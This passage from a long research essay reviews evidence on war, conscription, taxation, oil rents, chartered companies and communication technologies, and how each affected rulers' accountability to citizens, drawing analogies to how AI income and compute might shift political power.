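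The railway result would be misleading if governments had built more track because they wanted large armies. Onorato and colleagues cite research by Dan Bogart showing that governments expecting war usually nationalised railways or changed their routes but, with a few exceptions, did not build more of them. They acknowledge having no similar evidence for missiles. They also used literacy as a rough measure of nationalism and found that nationalism and railways reinforced each other. Nationalism may have made people willing to fight, but states needed railways to field millions of them.

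A government that needed millions of soldiers had reason to offer them something in return. In a model by Alberto Alesina, Bryony Reich and Alessandro Riboni, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017), elites that move from mercenaries to conscripts provide more public goods and keep less for themselves. They also promote a common national identity, which makes people more willing to fight but gives them no power.

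In *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (2012), Scheve and Stasavage studied a more specific concession, higher taxes on the rich, by comparing inheritance taxes in nineteen countries from 1816 to 2000. They counted a country as mobilised for mass war if it was fighting another state and at least 2% of its people served in the armed forces. Top rates rose strongly with such wars, but the study found little evidence that extending the vote raised them. Income taxes followed a similar pattern in the First World War, when the top American rate rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918.

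Scheve and Stasavage argue that people saw heavy taxes on the rich as compensation. If the state conscripted the labour of the poor, people thought, it should also conscript the wealth of the rich, some of whom were making money from the war. A simpler explanation is that governments were desperate for revenue and took it where they could find it. Scheve and Stasavage reply that earlier wars had also been ruinously expensive without leading to such taxes. Britain's income tax of 1799, introduced to fund the war against France, took at most 10% of anyone's income. This is some evidence for their view, but a government in 1799 also knew much less about what people earned.

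### Whether soldiers got the vote

The vote would be a bigger concession than a tax, and researchers disagree about whether conscription helped bring it about. John Ferejohn and Frances Rosenbluth argue in *Forged Through Fire* (2016) that rulers extended political rights when they needed many ordinary people to fight. In Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni's model, citizens fight harder for a country they have a share in, so an elite facing a dangerous enemy gives them the vote. Swedish campaigners used the slogan "one man, one gun, one vote".

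The dates fit some countries far better than others.

| Country | Conscription of most men | Equal vote for most men |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1916 | 1918 |
| Sweden (lower house) | 1901 | 1909 |
| Japan | 1873 | 1925 |
| Prussia (its own parliament) | 1814 | 1918 |
| France | 1872 | 1848 |

Prussia conscripted men for a century while an electoral system based on tax payments let the richest few per cent choose a third of the electors. In France, the vote came before conscription. Most British men could already vote by 1884, when the army was still made up of volunteers, so the short gap between conscription and wider suffrage in Britain is weak evidence that one caused the other. Five selected countries cannot show how often conscription leads to the vote, but they show that it does not always do so, or do so quickly.

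Defenders of the theory can say that fighting a hard war matters, rather than having a conscription law. Prussia did get an equal franchise at the end of the First World War, but it came through a revolution that sailors and soldiers had begun, which fits Acemoglu and Robinson's theory at least as well. Conscription gives ordinary men a service to withhold, but also weapons, training and contact with one another. A ruler may give them the vote to make them fight or to stop them revolting, and it is impossible to tell which from the dates alone.

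If people held the vote only because governments needed them as soldiers, voting rights in the rich democracies should have weakened as mass armies declined after 1970, but they did not. Taxes on the rich did fall, with the top American income tax rate going from 70% in 1980 to 28% in 1988. A weaker wartime case for taxing the rich could explain this, but so could competition for mobile capital and changing economic ideas.

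### Muskets and fortresses

In his October 1945 essay *You and the Atom Bomb*, George Orwell proposed that ages in which the dominant weapon was expensive or difficult to make tended towards despotism, while cheap and simple weapons gave ordinary people a chance. He thought tanks, battleships and bombers favoured the strong, and he credited muskets and rifles, which favoured the weak, with the success of the American and French revolutions. He feared that atomic bombs would leave two or three enormous states, each impossible to conquer and permanently hostile to the others.

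This rule is hard to apply because it is unclear what counts as the weapon. Gunpowder spread across Europe and Asia, and a village blacksmith could repair a musket. But a ruler who wanted to hold territory also needed cannon, fortresses that could resist cannon, and soldiers who trained with firearms all year. In eighteenth-century England, even a smaller warship cost more than the capital of the largest industrial companies, according to Gennaioli and Voth. These expensive forces decided most wars between states, although the cheaper weapons were useful to everyone.

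Orwell's own examples are mixed in the same way. The American rebels had muskets, but in the first years of the war most of their gunpowder came from abroad, much of it from France, which later sent a fleet and an army. People also often leave out Orwell's condition that a simple weapon helps the weak only while there is no answer to it.

Gunpowder did not strengthen every state that had it. The Ottomans fought expensive wars with cannon and large armies, but their taxes stayed low relative to wages. Gennaioli and Voth suggest that money mattered less to them because they also faced nomads, against whom gunpowder was much less effective. The fairest version of Orwell's rule would therefore be about the cost of everything needed to defeat one's actual opponents.

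In *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI*, Jay Stanley (2025) of the American Civil Liberties Union applies Orwell's distinction to language models. When ChatGPT appeared in 2022, it looked to him like a tank, because only a few giant companies could build such a model. By August 2025 he thought language models might turn out more like muskets, since more companies could make them and some ran on local machines. He suggests watching whether training remains a project on the scale of a particle collider, whether people can run the models they want on their own hardware, and whether open-source research stays healthy.

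These are good things to watch, but the history of gunpowder is a reason to add the cost of using AI at scale. Many people can afford to run a model on a home computer, as many could afford a musket, but a contest that depends on running a million copies at once requires a data centre, which, like a fortress, few can afford. Design can also change a technology's effect on power. Stanley notes that photocopiers helped Soviet dissidents spread forbidden texts, and that manufacturers later built in markings that can link a copy to the machine that made it.

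### A company that taxed and made war

The British East India Company is the usual example of a private firm that became a government, though it did not do so by trade alone. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) cites it as a precedent for the power of AI companies because by the nineteenth century it had an army, a structure of government and tax revenue.

The East India Company got its first powers from the English crown. Elizabeth I gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia in 1600, and charters under Charles II allowed it to fortify its settlements, administer justice, coin money and make war on non-Christian rulers. The historian Philip Stern argues in *The Company-State* (2011) that the Company was already a kind of government in the seventeenth century, when it ruled only a few ports and islands.

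The East India Company gained its power over large territories through Indian politics. During wars with the French in the 1740s and 1750s, it built up an army of mostly Indian soldiers. In 1757 it defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey with help from his own commander and local bankers who wanted him gone. After another victory, the Mughal emperor granted it the right in 1765 to collect the taxes of Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. The Company could then use these taxes to pay its army and buy Indian goods, so it depended much less on money from London. It kept collecting taxes through a famine in 1769–70 that killed millions.

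From 1767 Parliament required the East India Company to pay the government £400,000 a year. It gained real control when the Company ran short of money. In 1773 the government lent the Company £1.4 million, and Parliament passed a law regulating how the Company governed its territories. In 1784 a government board took charge of the Company's political and military policy. Later charters ended its monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and stopped its remaining trade in 1833. The Crown took over its territories and army in 1858, after a large rebellion that began among its Indian soldiers.

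The British state could do this because the Company depended on it throughout. The Company's charter expired about every twenty years, it relied on the Royal Navy against European rivals, and its directors and shareholders lived in Britain. The state was slow to act partly because many members of Parliament owned Company stock and the government benefited from the Company's payments. Singh and Reuel criticise accounts that treat governments and AI companies only as adversaries, because each often strengthens the other, and the Company's history supports their criticism.

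The settlement also shows why transferring power from a company to a state may do little for the people under their rule. Shareholders lost control of India but kept a dividend of 10.5%, which the law of 1833 charged to Indian taxes. Indians had no vote in the Company or, after 1858, in the parliament that replaced it.

### How far the history carries over to AI

AI companies have no territory or armies, and they cannot tax people who never agreed to deal with them, but like the East India Company they need their home state. According to Singh and Reuel, a government can withhold resources such as electricity, chips and public cloud resources from an AI company, which can respond by, for example, relocating or refusing to comply. The East India Company's case suggests that it matters which side would run out of time or money first. Parliament had little success in controlling the Company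 while Bengal's taxes seemed to make it rich, but much more once the Company needed a loan.

The competition between states may carry over too. In a Foundation for American Innovation essay, Samuel Hammond describes how European kingdoms that built armies and professional tax offices forced their neighbours to do the same. He argues that small self-governing communities would again merge or be conquered unless technology changed dramatically. It is unclear how much compute will matter in a conflict between states that all have good AI models. If it matters as much as money does in Gennaioli and Voth's model when *λ* is 3, countries with little compute might stop competing even though they can use the same AI models as everyone else.

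The most important difference is that none of these changes made people in general less necessary. Expensive wars made rulers depend on taxpayers and lenders, and railways made them depend on millions of recruits. Guided missiles reduced the need for soldiers, but governments still relied largely on taxes from people who worked. The survival of voting rights since 1970 is therefore only partly reassuring. It shows that citizens can keep their rights after losing one source of leverage, but Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI would remove several at once. Armies that need no soldiers would also be far outside the range of Onorato and colleagues' data.

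These studies also contain fewer independent cases than they appear to. The 101 territories that Cox and colleagues studied belonged to nine monarchies, and a king who went to war did so for all his territories. If he then weakened the assemblies in ten of them, the data would show ten reforms that perhaps came from one decision. Railways spread through the great powers within a few decades, so their effects are hard to separate from those of other changes in the same period, such as mass schooling or heavy industry.

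Survivorship bias is another problem. Suppose expensive wars lead 40 rulers to build tax offices, and neighbours conquer the 30 whose efforts fail. Someone who studied only the ten survivors would conclude that war always builds strong states, when it did so in a quarter of cases. Cox and colleagues reduce this problem by starting with every major territory that the monarchies they study contained in 1500. No one has done the same for company-states. The Dutch East India Company, which also had an army and ruled territory, was bankrupt by the end of the eighteenth century, and many smaller chartered companies failed long before. The British company is famous because it was unusually successful, so it is a poor guide to how often a powerful firm comes to rule.

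The speed of change also differs. English towns held Farm Grants for generations before their MPs helped to pass the Reform Act, and Parliament removed the Company from power 85 years after first passing a law to regulate it. If citizens and legislatures took that long to respond to AI, the systems would have changed many times before they acted.

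## Statistical studies and field experiments on taxation and accountability

Kings who needed money sometimes gave a parliament more power and sometimes took power away from it. Oil-funded governments provide a larger set of cases for testing whether rulers answer to the people who fund them. By 2006, 49 countries produced at least $100 worth of oil and gas per person a year, and many of their governments received large revenues without having to tax their people. Researchers have also run experiments that randomly vary whom a government asks for taxes, or what people learn about where its money comes from.

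The rentier-state hypothesis is that a government funded mainly by income such as oil revenue will be less accountable to its population. Hussein Mahdavy gave the term "rentier state" its present meaning in a 1970 study of Iran. Hazem Beblawi later narrowed it to states that receive the money directly from foreigners, in economies where only a few people help produce it. His definition could also fit a government funded mainly by canal or pipeline fees. It excludes most farm exporters, because farming employs many people and the money usually goes to them first.

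### Low taxes, patronage and repression

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) collected possible mechanisms for such an effect from two decades of case studies, mostly on the Middle East. The simplest is that people who pay little or no tax have less reason to ask what the government does with its money. The Middle East specialist John Waterbury disputed this even for that region, arguing that heavy taxes there had provoked revolts, especially in the countryside, but that the revolts had not turned into pressure for democracy.

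Patronage is another possible mechanism. A government with oil money can hand out jobs, contracts and subsidies, so fewer people want to oppose it. It can also use the money to keep businesses and associations dependent on the state, which leaves fewer independent groups to demand political rights. The third mechanism is repression. Citizens of an oil state may want democracy as much as anyone else, but their government can afford more soldiers and police to stop them. Governments that rely on patronage and those that rely on repression could look equally undemocratic in the statistics, even though life may be more comfortable under patronage.

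Ross tested the hypothesis with data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and measured oil as the value of fuel exports relative to national income. He controlled for average income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the group of rich Western democracies, and the country's democracy score five years earlier. Each extra percentage point of oil exports was associated with a democracy score about 0.035 points lower five years later. At the oil export levels of Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait in 1995, the difference is about 1.5 points.

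Oil also makes a country richer, which raises the score. Take a country of 20 million people with an average income of $1,720 and no oil. A new field that exports $10 billion a year would raise national income from $34.4 billion to $44.4 billion, and oil would make up 22.5% of the new total. In Ross's model, the oil lowers the score by 0.78 points and the higher income raises it by 0.24, for a net drop of 0.54. If the average income were $8,000, the net drop from the same field would be only 0.16 points. Exports of food and other farm products had no negative effect, as the hypothesis predicts.

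The evidence for the mechanisms was weaker. Ross added a measure of each one to the model to see how much of oil's apparent effect it absorbed. The share of revenue from taxes on income, profits, goods and services absorbed 17%, government consumption 7%, and military spending 6%, leaving most of the effect unexplained. The tax result also disappeared when Ross looked for an effect after two or three years, which fits badly with the theory that taxpayers gain influence slowly. He called these tests suggestive, since the data were incomplete and overrepresented rich democracies.

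### Two centuries of data

Countries that depend on oil differ from others in ways that may explain both their oil dependence and dictatorship. Suppose two countries each export $10 billion of oil, but one has a badly run economy worth $20 billion and the other a thriving economy worth $100 billion. Oil makes up half of the first economy and a tenth of the second. If bad government drove investors away from the first country, it is part of the reason that country depends on oil.

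A fixed-effects model compares each country with itself over time, which removes the influence of anything about it that stays the same, such as its geography or colonial past. Ross mentioned in a footnote that oil's effect was not statistically significant when he used such a model. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo centred *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) on this kind of comparison, using data going back to 1800.

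Haber and Menaldo first plotted resource income against democracy in 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals. As resource income rose, democracy seemed to fall in eight countries and rise in 19. The other 26 showed no clear pattern. The researchers then ran statistical models on up to 163 countries and again found no general tendency for resources to harm democracy. In their main model, higher oil income was associated with slightly more democracy.

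Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The big oil change*, reanalysed the same data. One of their objections was that the country graphs had no comparison group. If the oil states' average democracy score rises from 30 to 40 out of 100 while that of similar countries without oil rises from 30 to 60, every oil state could look as if it had benefited from oil, even though it might have become far more democratic without oil. This objection does not apply to Haber and Menaldo's models of all 163 countries, which include countries without oil.

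The other objection is that Haber and Menaldo assumed oil had the same effect throughout the two centuries, although for most of that time there was hardly any oil to study. No country produced $100 worth per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Andersen and Ross therefore compared how often countries became democratic before and after 1980.

| Period | Level of oil income per person that counts as an oil producer | Yearly chance of becoming democratic, other countries | Yearly chance, oil producers |
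|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | $100 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | $100 | 3.70% | 1.56% |
| 1940–1980 | $500 | 1.66% | 1.90% |
| 1981–2002 | $500 | 3.51% | 0.74% |

Small yearly differences add up. At the yearly rates for 1981–2002, a dictatorship without oil would have had a 56% chance of becoming democratic over those 22 years, compared with 29% for one with at least $100 worth of oil per person. The oil producers became democratic about as often as before, while the other countries democratised much more often. Oil seems to have protected dictators from a wave of democratisation, which is different from turning democracies into dictatorships.

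Andersen and Ross also added a break to Haber and Menaldo's main model, so that oil's effect could differ before and after a given year. The effect after the break was negative but too uncertain to distinguish from zero when the break came at 1980, and clearly negative when it came at 1982 or later. In a model of outcomes five years ahead, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person was associated with a loss of 1 point out of 100 if the break came at 1980, and 4.7 points if it came at 1984.

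These effects are modest. Andersen and Ross estimate that oil explains about 3% of the changes in democracy within oil-producing countries after 1984, or about 4.5% if it matters only in dictatorships. They think their model understates the effect because it combines dictatorships and democracies, while other studies find that oil keeps dictatorships in place but has no average effect on existing democracies.

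The pattern could also have another cause. Of the eleven countries that were already significant producers in 1960 and remained so, six lie around the Persian Gulf. The models control for how democratic each country's region was, but they may not control for everything else that kept the wave of democratisation from reaching the Gulf.

*Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* gives a reason to doubt that the effect is universal. It cites Thad Dunning's finding that oil-rich countries in Latin America were more democratic on average than their neighbours, and that dictatorships there were more likely to become democratic if they had oil. Dunning argues in *Crude Democracy* (2008) that oil money can reduce the pressure to tax the rich, which gives the elite in very unequal countries less to fear from majority rule. He accepts that oil replaces taxes but reaches the opposite conclusion about democracy, so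 the effect of non-tax revenue seems to depend on who had been blocking democracy.

Even so, the hypothesis has fairly good support when limited to dictatorships since about 1980. In a later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), Ross concluded that there was robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable, though he is a party to the dispute.

### Who received the oil money

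Andersen and Ross think the break came around 1980 because governments had only recently gained control of the oil money. Until the late 1960s, a handful of Western companies, often called the Seven Sisters, dominated the industry outside the West. They owned or controlled the local firms that pumped the oil and most of the world's oil shipping and marketing. They could also sell oil cheaply from one subsidiary to another, so little of the profit appeared in the country that produced it.

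In the 1960s and 1970s, oil became scarcer and the main exporters began to coordinate through the Organization of Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC). Governments rewrote contracts in their favour, and almost every oil exporter in the developing world seized foreign companies' assets. Nationalisations peaked between 1973 and 1976. According to one study that Andersen and Ross cite, takeovers raised governments' share of oil profits from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

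The hypothesis concerns governments that do not need taxpayers, so oil that mostly enriches a foreign company should have less effect. The timing fits this well. But Andersen and Ross acknowledge that they cannot prove the connection, because they lacked reliable data on when each government took control. Such data could show whether the effect began earlier where nationalisation came earlier. Oil prices also rose steeply in 1973–74 and 1978–79, which would have raised government revenue even if governments' share of the profits had not changed.

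Governments also used new money in different ways. *Resource Windfalls and Local Government Behavior* examines a 1999 reform in Indonesia that gave some districts a share of natural resource revenue. It compares them with neighbouring districts across a provincial border that received none. The districts with the windfall spent more but did not lower local taxes. If this is typical, new resource money would at first have its effect through patronage or public services rather than low taxes.

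### A tax campaign in Kananga

Even good data on oil states cannot show whether taxation itself makes people demand more from a government, because governments choose whom to tax. Weigel (2020), in *The participation dividend of taxation*, studied a tax campaign that was assigned at random. The provincial government in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo, was about to start its first campaign to collect property tax from ordinary residents, and it agreed to choose at random which of the city's neighbourhoods would receive door-to-door tax collectors. The analysis covers 356 neighbourhoods.

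Weigel explained in a World Bank blog post that he could not use voting to measure political participation, because Congo had postponed its elections indefinitely, and that surveys about political engagement are often unreliable. He and the government therefore created two real ways to take part. The government held town hall meetings about taxes and public spending, and residents could submit evaluations of its performance.

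The campaign raised the share of property owners who paid from 0.1% to 11.6%. Participation rose by about 5 percentage points, or 31%, which implies an increase from roughly 16% to 21%. Weigel calculated that the average resident gave up time and money worth a day's household income to participate, and residents of the taxed neighbourhoods gave up 43% more than the others.

The rise in participation is large compared with the number of people who paid. If only the extra taxpayers had responded, more than two in five of them would have had to take part because of the tax. Some people who never paid probably responded to the visit itself. Residents of the taxed neighbourhoods also came to believe that the government had more revenue, lost less of it to leakage, and had a greater responsibility to provide public goods.

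This leaves two explanations. People may have taken part because the government was asking for their money, or because the campaign convinced them that the government was competent enough to be worth talking to. These explanations lead to different predictions about a state with income from sources other than taxes. If the second is right, a government that became rich from oil or AI might hear more from its citizens even if it taxed nobody, as long as they saw that it could get things done.

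Weigel's experiment measured what citizens did, and the government had agreed in advance to listen. The experiment therefore supports the first half of the bargaining theory, that taxation makes people demand more, but it does not test whether rulers concede to those demands. Cox and colleagues' history of European parliaments suggests that rulers often do not.

### Experiments on where the money comes from

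Paler (2013), in *Keeping the Public Purse*, compared taxes directly with windfalls, meaning income such as oil revenue or foreign aid that a government receives without taxing its people. She built experiments into a public awareness campaign with 1,863 citizens in Indonesia, and varied both the source of revenue and the information that people received. She found that citizens were more motivated to monitor and punish a government when they paid taxes, according to the Center for Global Development's *Do Aid or Oil Revenue Windfalls Really Undermine Accountability?*

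Other researchers later reran her analysis with her data and code. A database of replications, in FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse*, records that they reproduced seven of the eight claims they checked, three precisely and four approximately. A simple calculation error is therefore unlikely to explain most of her results, but only a new experiment could show whether people elsewhere would react the same way.

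Experiments in Ghana and Uganda produced a different result. In *Oil and Aid Revenue Produce Equal Demands for Accountability as Taxes* (2019), Brandon de la Cuesta, Helen Milner, Daniel Nielson and Stephen Knack describe the same experiment run on representative samples of citizens in both countries. They varied whether the government money in question came from taxes, oil or aid, then gave participants a chance to press for scrutiny of how it was spent. About half signed petitions and donated money for this purpose, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Taxation without Representation?*. Participants were no more willing to do this for tax money than for oil or aid money. The researchers also ran a similar experiment on more than 500 members of parliament, according to *On Revenues and Accountability* (2018).

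De la Cuesta, Milner and their colleagues suggest two reasons. People in both countries may feel that all public money belongs to them, whatever its source. Many also pay most of their taxes through value-added tax (VAT), which they may hardly notice because shops include it in their prices.

*Foreign Aid, Oil Revenues, and Political Accountability*, a related project by Nielson, Milner, de la Cuesta and Lucy Martin, compared aid with oil in six survey and laboratory experiments in the same two countries. None found a difference in how much accountability people demanded, including one that gave Ugandans especially strong information about the size of both kinds of funds. However, Uganda had not yet begun to produce oil commercially, so its people had no experience of a government that relied on oil revenue.

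These results may be consistent with Weigel's. In Kananga, tax collectors went to residents' homes, while an experiment that describes a source of revenue mainly changes what people know. Taxation may affect people because they have to hand over money, in which case reading about it would do little.

de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Do Indirect Taxes Bite?*, develop the point about hidden taxes. They argue that direct taxes, such as income tax, lead people to demand more accountability, while less visible taxes such as VAT may put much less pressure on governments. Indirect taxes now supply most tax revenue worldwide. If this argument is right, a government could raise a great deal from its citizens without hearing much from them about how it spends the money.

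That would be a drawback of the consumption taxes that Korinek and Lockwood recommend as wages become less important. Someone living on dividends or a state payment would still pay tax on everything she bought, but she might not think of herself as a taxpayer. A government could make the tax more noticeable by printing the amount on every receipt or sending each household a yearly statement, but it would have little reason to do so if it preferred not to answer questions.

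### Norway and Alaska

Norway is the usual counterexample to the rentier-state hypothesis. Companies found its first large oilfield in 1969, more than half a century after both men and women could vote in national elections, and its democracy did not weaken. Ross observed in 2001 that large oil discoveries had no discernible antidemocratic effect in Norway, Britain or the United States. This agrees with the finding that oil mainly helps existing dictatorships survive.

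Norway is a weaker test of what happens when a state stops needing its citizens, because most of its revenue still comes from sources other than oil, including heavy taxes on wages and consumption. The government puts its oil income into a public investment fund and aims to spend only about 3% of the fund's value a year. Voters who already controlled the government had a say in these choices, which kept the state dependent on taxpayers.

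Alaska relies even less on taxing its residents. It abolished its personal income tax in 1980 and has no statewide sales tax. Since 1982 it has paid almost every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built from oil revenue. Alaskans pay their state little directly, yet they have kept competitive elections. However, they are also citizens of a larger democracy, whose courts protect their right to vote and whose federal government taxes their incomes. A governor could not use the oil money to raise an army and rule without elections.

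In 2016, Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend to $1,022, about half of what the usual formula would have produced. Alaska's Supreme Court ruled the next year that residents had no automatic right to the full amount, because the legislature and governor decide each year how much to pay. In 2018, Mike Dunleavy won the governorship after promising larger dividends. Alaskans care about public money that didn't come from their taxes, which supports the idea that a feeling of ownership can replace the experience of paying tax. The court case also shows that a dividend may depend on continued support from a political majority.

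### From oil income to AI income

Drago and Laine expect a government that lives on AI profits to behave like one that lives on oil. The evidence supports the narrower claim that such income would probably help a dictatorship survive. The oil data show little sign that it would destroy an established democracy, but the democracies that received oil money still had working populations and human armies, so the data cannot show what would happen without either.

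Even the richest oil state needs some workers and soldiers, and the soldiers might change sides. In Ross's data, oil exporters spent more on their armed forces but did not have significantly more soldiers relative to their workforce.

However, foreigners do most of the work in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and they have little influence because many risk losing their right to stay if they lose their jobs. The Russian peasants in Tilly's account had little influence either. The two Gulf countries' own citizens are a small minority who receive generous benefits. A state that used AI for most work might treat its citizens similarly, but the Gulf states were monarchies before they had oil money, so their example doesn't show that a democracy would become like them.

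The largest difference between oil and AI is that nationalisation gave oil profits to governments, while AI profits currently go mostly to private companies. If this continued, most countries would resemble oil producers before the 1970s, a period for which Andersen and Ross found no strong evidence that oil prevented democratisation. Governments might instead have to please companies that could invest elsewhere.

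AI would be harder for a government to seize than oil was for the producing states of the 1970s. An oilfield keeps producing if the state can hire people to run it. A state that seized a data centre would get the machines but not necessarily the right to run the best models, the people who improve them or the next generation of chips. OPEC's members also controlled enough of the world's oil to bargain together, whereas most governments have no comparable share of the AI industry. The United States and China are in a stronger position because leading developers are under their jurisdiction.

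A public fund that owned shares in AI companies would give the government a large income that does not depend on its citizens' work, as would heavy taxes on those companies. According to the rentier-state hypothesis, such income makes a government less accountable to its citizens. Norway's record suggests that an established democracy can manage this risk, but in a dictatorship the same fund could pay for patronage and police. Who controls the government when the money arrives therefore seems to matter more than whether the fund exists.

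Broad access to AI could make it easier for citizens to hold such a government to account. Participating in Kananga cost people a day's household income, but with an AI system that read the budget and drafted a complaint, it might take only a few minutes. Officials might then take each complaint less seriously, because it would no longer show that the sender cared enough to give up a day's income. None of these experiments gave citizens such tools or removed a government's need for their taxes or labour, so they cannot show whether easier scrutiny would make up for that loss.

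## What happened when printing, phones, the internet and facial recognition spread

Several earlier technologies made it easier for people to criticise their rulers or organise against them, and economists have studied who gained as each one spread. The main difficulty is that these technologies did not spread at random. A rich port, for example, may get both a printing press and rebellious citizens because it is a rich port. Most of these studies therefore use an instrument, something that influenced which places got the technology but should not have affected their politics in any other way.

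### The press and the Reformation

Several writers, including Samuel Hammond, compare AI to the printing press. Johannes Gutenberg built Europe's first press with movable type in Mainz around 1450. By 1500, 60 of the 100 largest European cities had a press, and the price of books fell by about 85%. When Martin Luther attacked abuses in the Catholic Church in 1517, printers spread his ideas in pamphlets of about eight pages, which people could read aloud to those who could not read. Many German-speaking cities turned Protestant over the following decades.

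Rubin (2014), in *Printing and Protestants*, tested whether cities with a press by 1500 were more likely to become Protestant. He used a city's distance from Mainz as the instrument for having a press. Gutenberg's associates kept their method of making metal type secret, so presses spread gradually outwards from Mainz. The table shows how many percentage points a press added to a city's chance of being Protestant in the working-paper version, Rubin (2012). Both columns control for a city's size, its universities and bishops, and its distance from the main centres of Protestant preaching.

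| Year | Ordinary comparison | Using distance from Mainz |
|---|---|---|
| 1530 | no clear difference | 52.1 |
| 1560 | 9.4 | 43.6 |
| 1600 | 11.0 | 28.7 |

The gap between the columns is very large. Rubin attributes this to the Church being one of the printers' biggest early customers, buying indulgences, ordinances and propaganda for a crusade against the Turks. Presses therefore often went to places where the Church was strong. These places were slower to turn Protestant, so an ordinary comparison hides much of printing's effect. That is plausible, but the larger figures depend on the assumption that distance from Mainz affected a city's religion only through printing. Rubin found that distance did not predict whether a city governed itself or had a bishop, which supports the assumption but doesn't prove it.

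Printers also worked for whoever paid them. Cologne was a leading printing centre and stayed Catholic. Dittmar and Seabold (2015), in *Media, Markets and Institutional Change*, found that competition between printers mattered as well as the technology. They used statistical models of language to classify the religious content of more than 108,000 books and pamphlets from German-speaking Europe. Their sample covers over 190 cities and towns, 55 of which had printing before 1517. Each additional printing firm in a city just before the Reformation was associated with about 20% more Protestant content.

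A city with several printers may already have been more open to new ideas. To deal with this, Dittmar and Seabold used the deaths of master printers, which changed the number of competitors at unpredictable times, and they reached the same conclusion. Their explanation is that a printer with no local rivals was usually the city's official printer and did not want to lose the council's orders, while an outsider had less to lose. Competition also made cities under a feudal lord much more likely to pass Protestant laws, but it made less difference in cities that were already free.

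If this carries over to AI, a country in which everyone uses the same company's model would be like a city with one printer. People there would have excellent access to AI, but their only supplier would have good reasons not to offend the government.

The Reformation moved power to rulers as well as ordinary people. Many princes and city councils welcomed the reformers to strengthen their own position against the Church, and cities that turned Protestant usually confiscated its wealth. The Peace of Augsburg in 1555 let most German princes choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for their subjects. Merchants may have gained too, since Dittmar and Seabold found in *New media and competition* that cities whose printers produced more business manuals grew faster.

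Authorities also learned to control the press. The Holy Roman Emperor banned Luther's writings in 1521, and the papacy issued its first general list of forbidden books in 1559. In 1557, the English Crown gave a London guild, the Stationers' Company, control of nearly all printing. The guild's members had a commercial reason to find and destroy illegal presses, which competed with their own.

### Phones, social networks and trust in government

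Mobile phones are a closer parallel to AI than the printing press because millions of people acquired one within a few years. *Liberation Technology* (Manacorda and Tesei, 2020) studied phone coverage and protest across Africa between 1998 and 2012. The phones used 2G networks, which carried calls and texts but very little internet. The study used lightning as an instrumental variable for coverage, since lightning damages phone equipment and slows the spread of coverage.

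Phones led to more protest only when the economy was doing badly. In *Liberation Technology*, published by Microeconomic Insights, two economists summarise their own research. They found that when economic growth fell by about 4 percentage points, protests per person rose 8% to 23% more in places with full phone coverage than in places with none, depending on which record of protests they used. The effect was larger in countries that were not democracies and where the state controlled the traditional media. About half the effect came from people being better informed and half from their being better able to coordinate.

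The main records of protest come from news reports, and journalists may hear about more protests in places where people have phones. Manacorda and Tesei therefore also used survey data on whether Africans said they had protested, and found very similar results. They did not study whether the protests achieved anything.

*Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) examines a larger network in a more capable state, Russia. In December 2011, people in many Russian cities protested against fraud in a parliamentary election. The study compares 625 cities by how many people used VK, the country's main social network. VK's founder, Pavel Durov, first invited students at his university in Saint Petersburg, who then brought in friends from home. Cities that happened to have sent more students to the university during Durov's years there therefore had more VK users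 later. The number of students they sent in earlier or later years made no such difference.

By this method, 10% more VK users raised the chance of a protest in a city by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19%. The network seems to have worked by helping people coordinate. Protests were smaller where users were split between VK and Facebook, although people discussed the fraud on both. Yet cities with more VK users also gave the government a higher share of the vote, which suggests that a network can make it easier for opponents to gather without increasing their number.

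The size of the effect is less certain than it first appeared. Enikolopov and colleagues (2023) later found that they had used the wrong coordinates for 58 of the cities and so had miscalculated distances to Moscow and Saint Petersburg. With the right distances, the home towns of Durov's fellow students barely predicted the number of VK users. A standard measure of an instrument's strength, which researchers usually want to be above 10, fell from 10.97 to about 0.7. The three economists think this happened because the two corrected distances are almost identical in the data, so the model cannot separate them. When they used driving distances instead, the original findings held.

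Their explanation is reasonable, and the direct link between Durov's fellow students and later protests remained after the correction. However, a simple comparison of cities, without the instrument, implies that 10% more users raised the chance of a protest by less than 1 percentage point. Social media probably helped Russians protest, but the estimated size of the effect depends heavily on the method.

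The widest of these studies, *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021), combined opinion surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries with maps of 3G, the first mobile networks on which people could easily browse the web and watch videos. It compared regions that got 3G earlier with those that got it later, using data on 2,232 regions from 2008 to 2017. In an average region, 39% of the population gained access over the decade, which lowered confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points from an average of 51%. According to FREE Policy Briefs' *Political Implications of the Rise of Mobile Broadband Internet* (2021), a rise of 2.2 percentage points in unemployment would have about the same effect on approval.

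Guriev and colleagues found that in countries that censored the internet, 3G still brought more people online but did not make them think worse of their government. Where the internet was free and the government controlled newspapers and television, 3G worsened people's opinion of their government more than average. This is a problem for measuring the spread of power by counting users, because people in both groups of countries had gained the same technology.

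Some of the lost confidence was deserved. After real corruption scandals, the belief that the government was corrupt rose more in regions with 3G than in regions without it. As 3G spread, approval of the government rose in the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark. Guriev and colleagues could not test how much false news also contributed to the loss of confidence. Across 102 European elections, a decade of 3G expansion reduced governing parties' vote share by 4.7 percentage points in an average region. Populist parties on the right and left gained, but other opposition parties did not.

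If Levi is right that people pay taxes partly because they trust their government, a government that people trust less may also find it harder to collect them. But 3G could lower trust without giving citizens more control over their government. Unlike voters in Europe, many people in the other countries could not vote out a party they disliked.

### When the state gains from the same network

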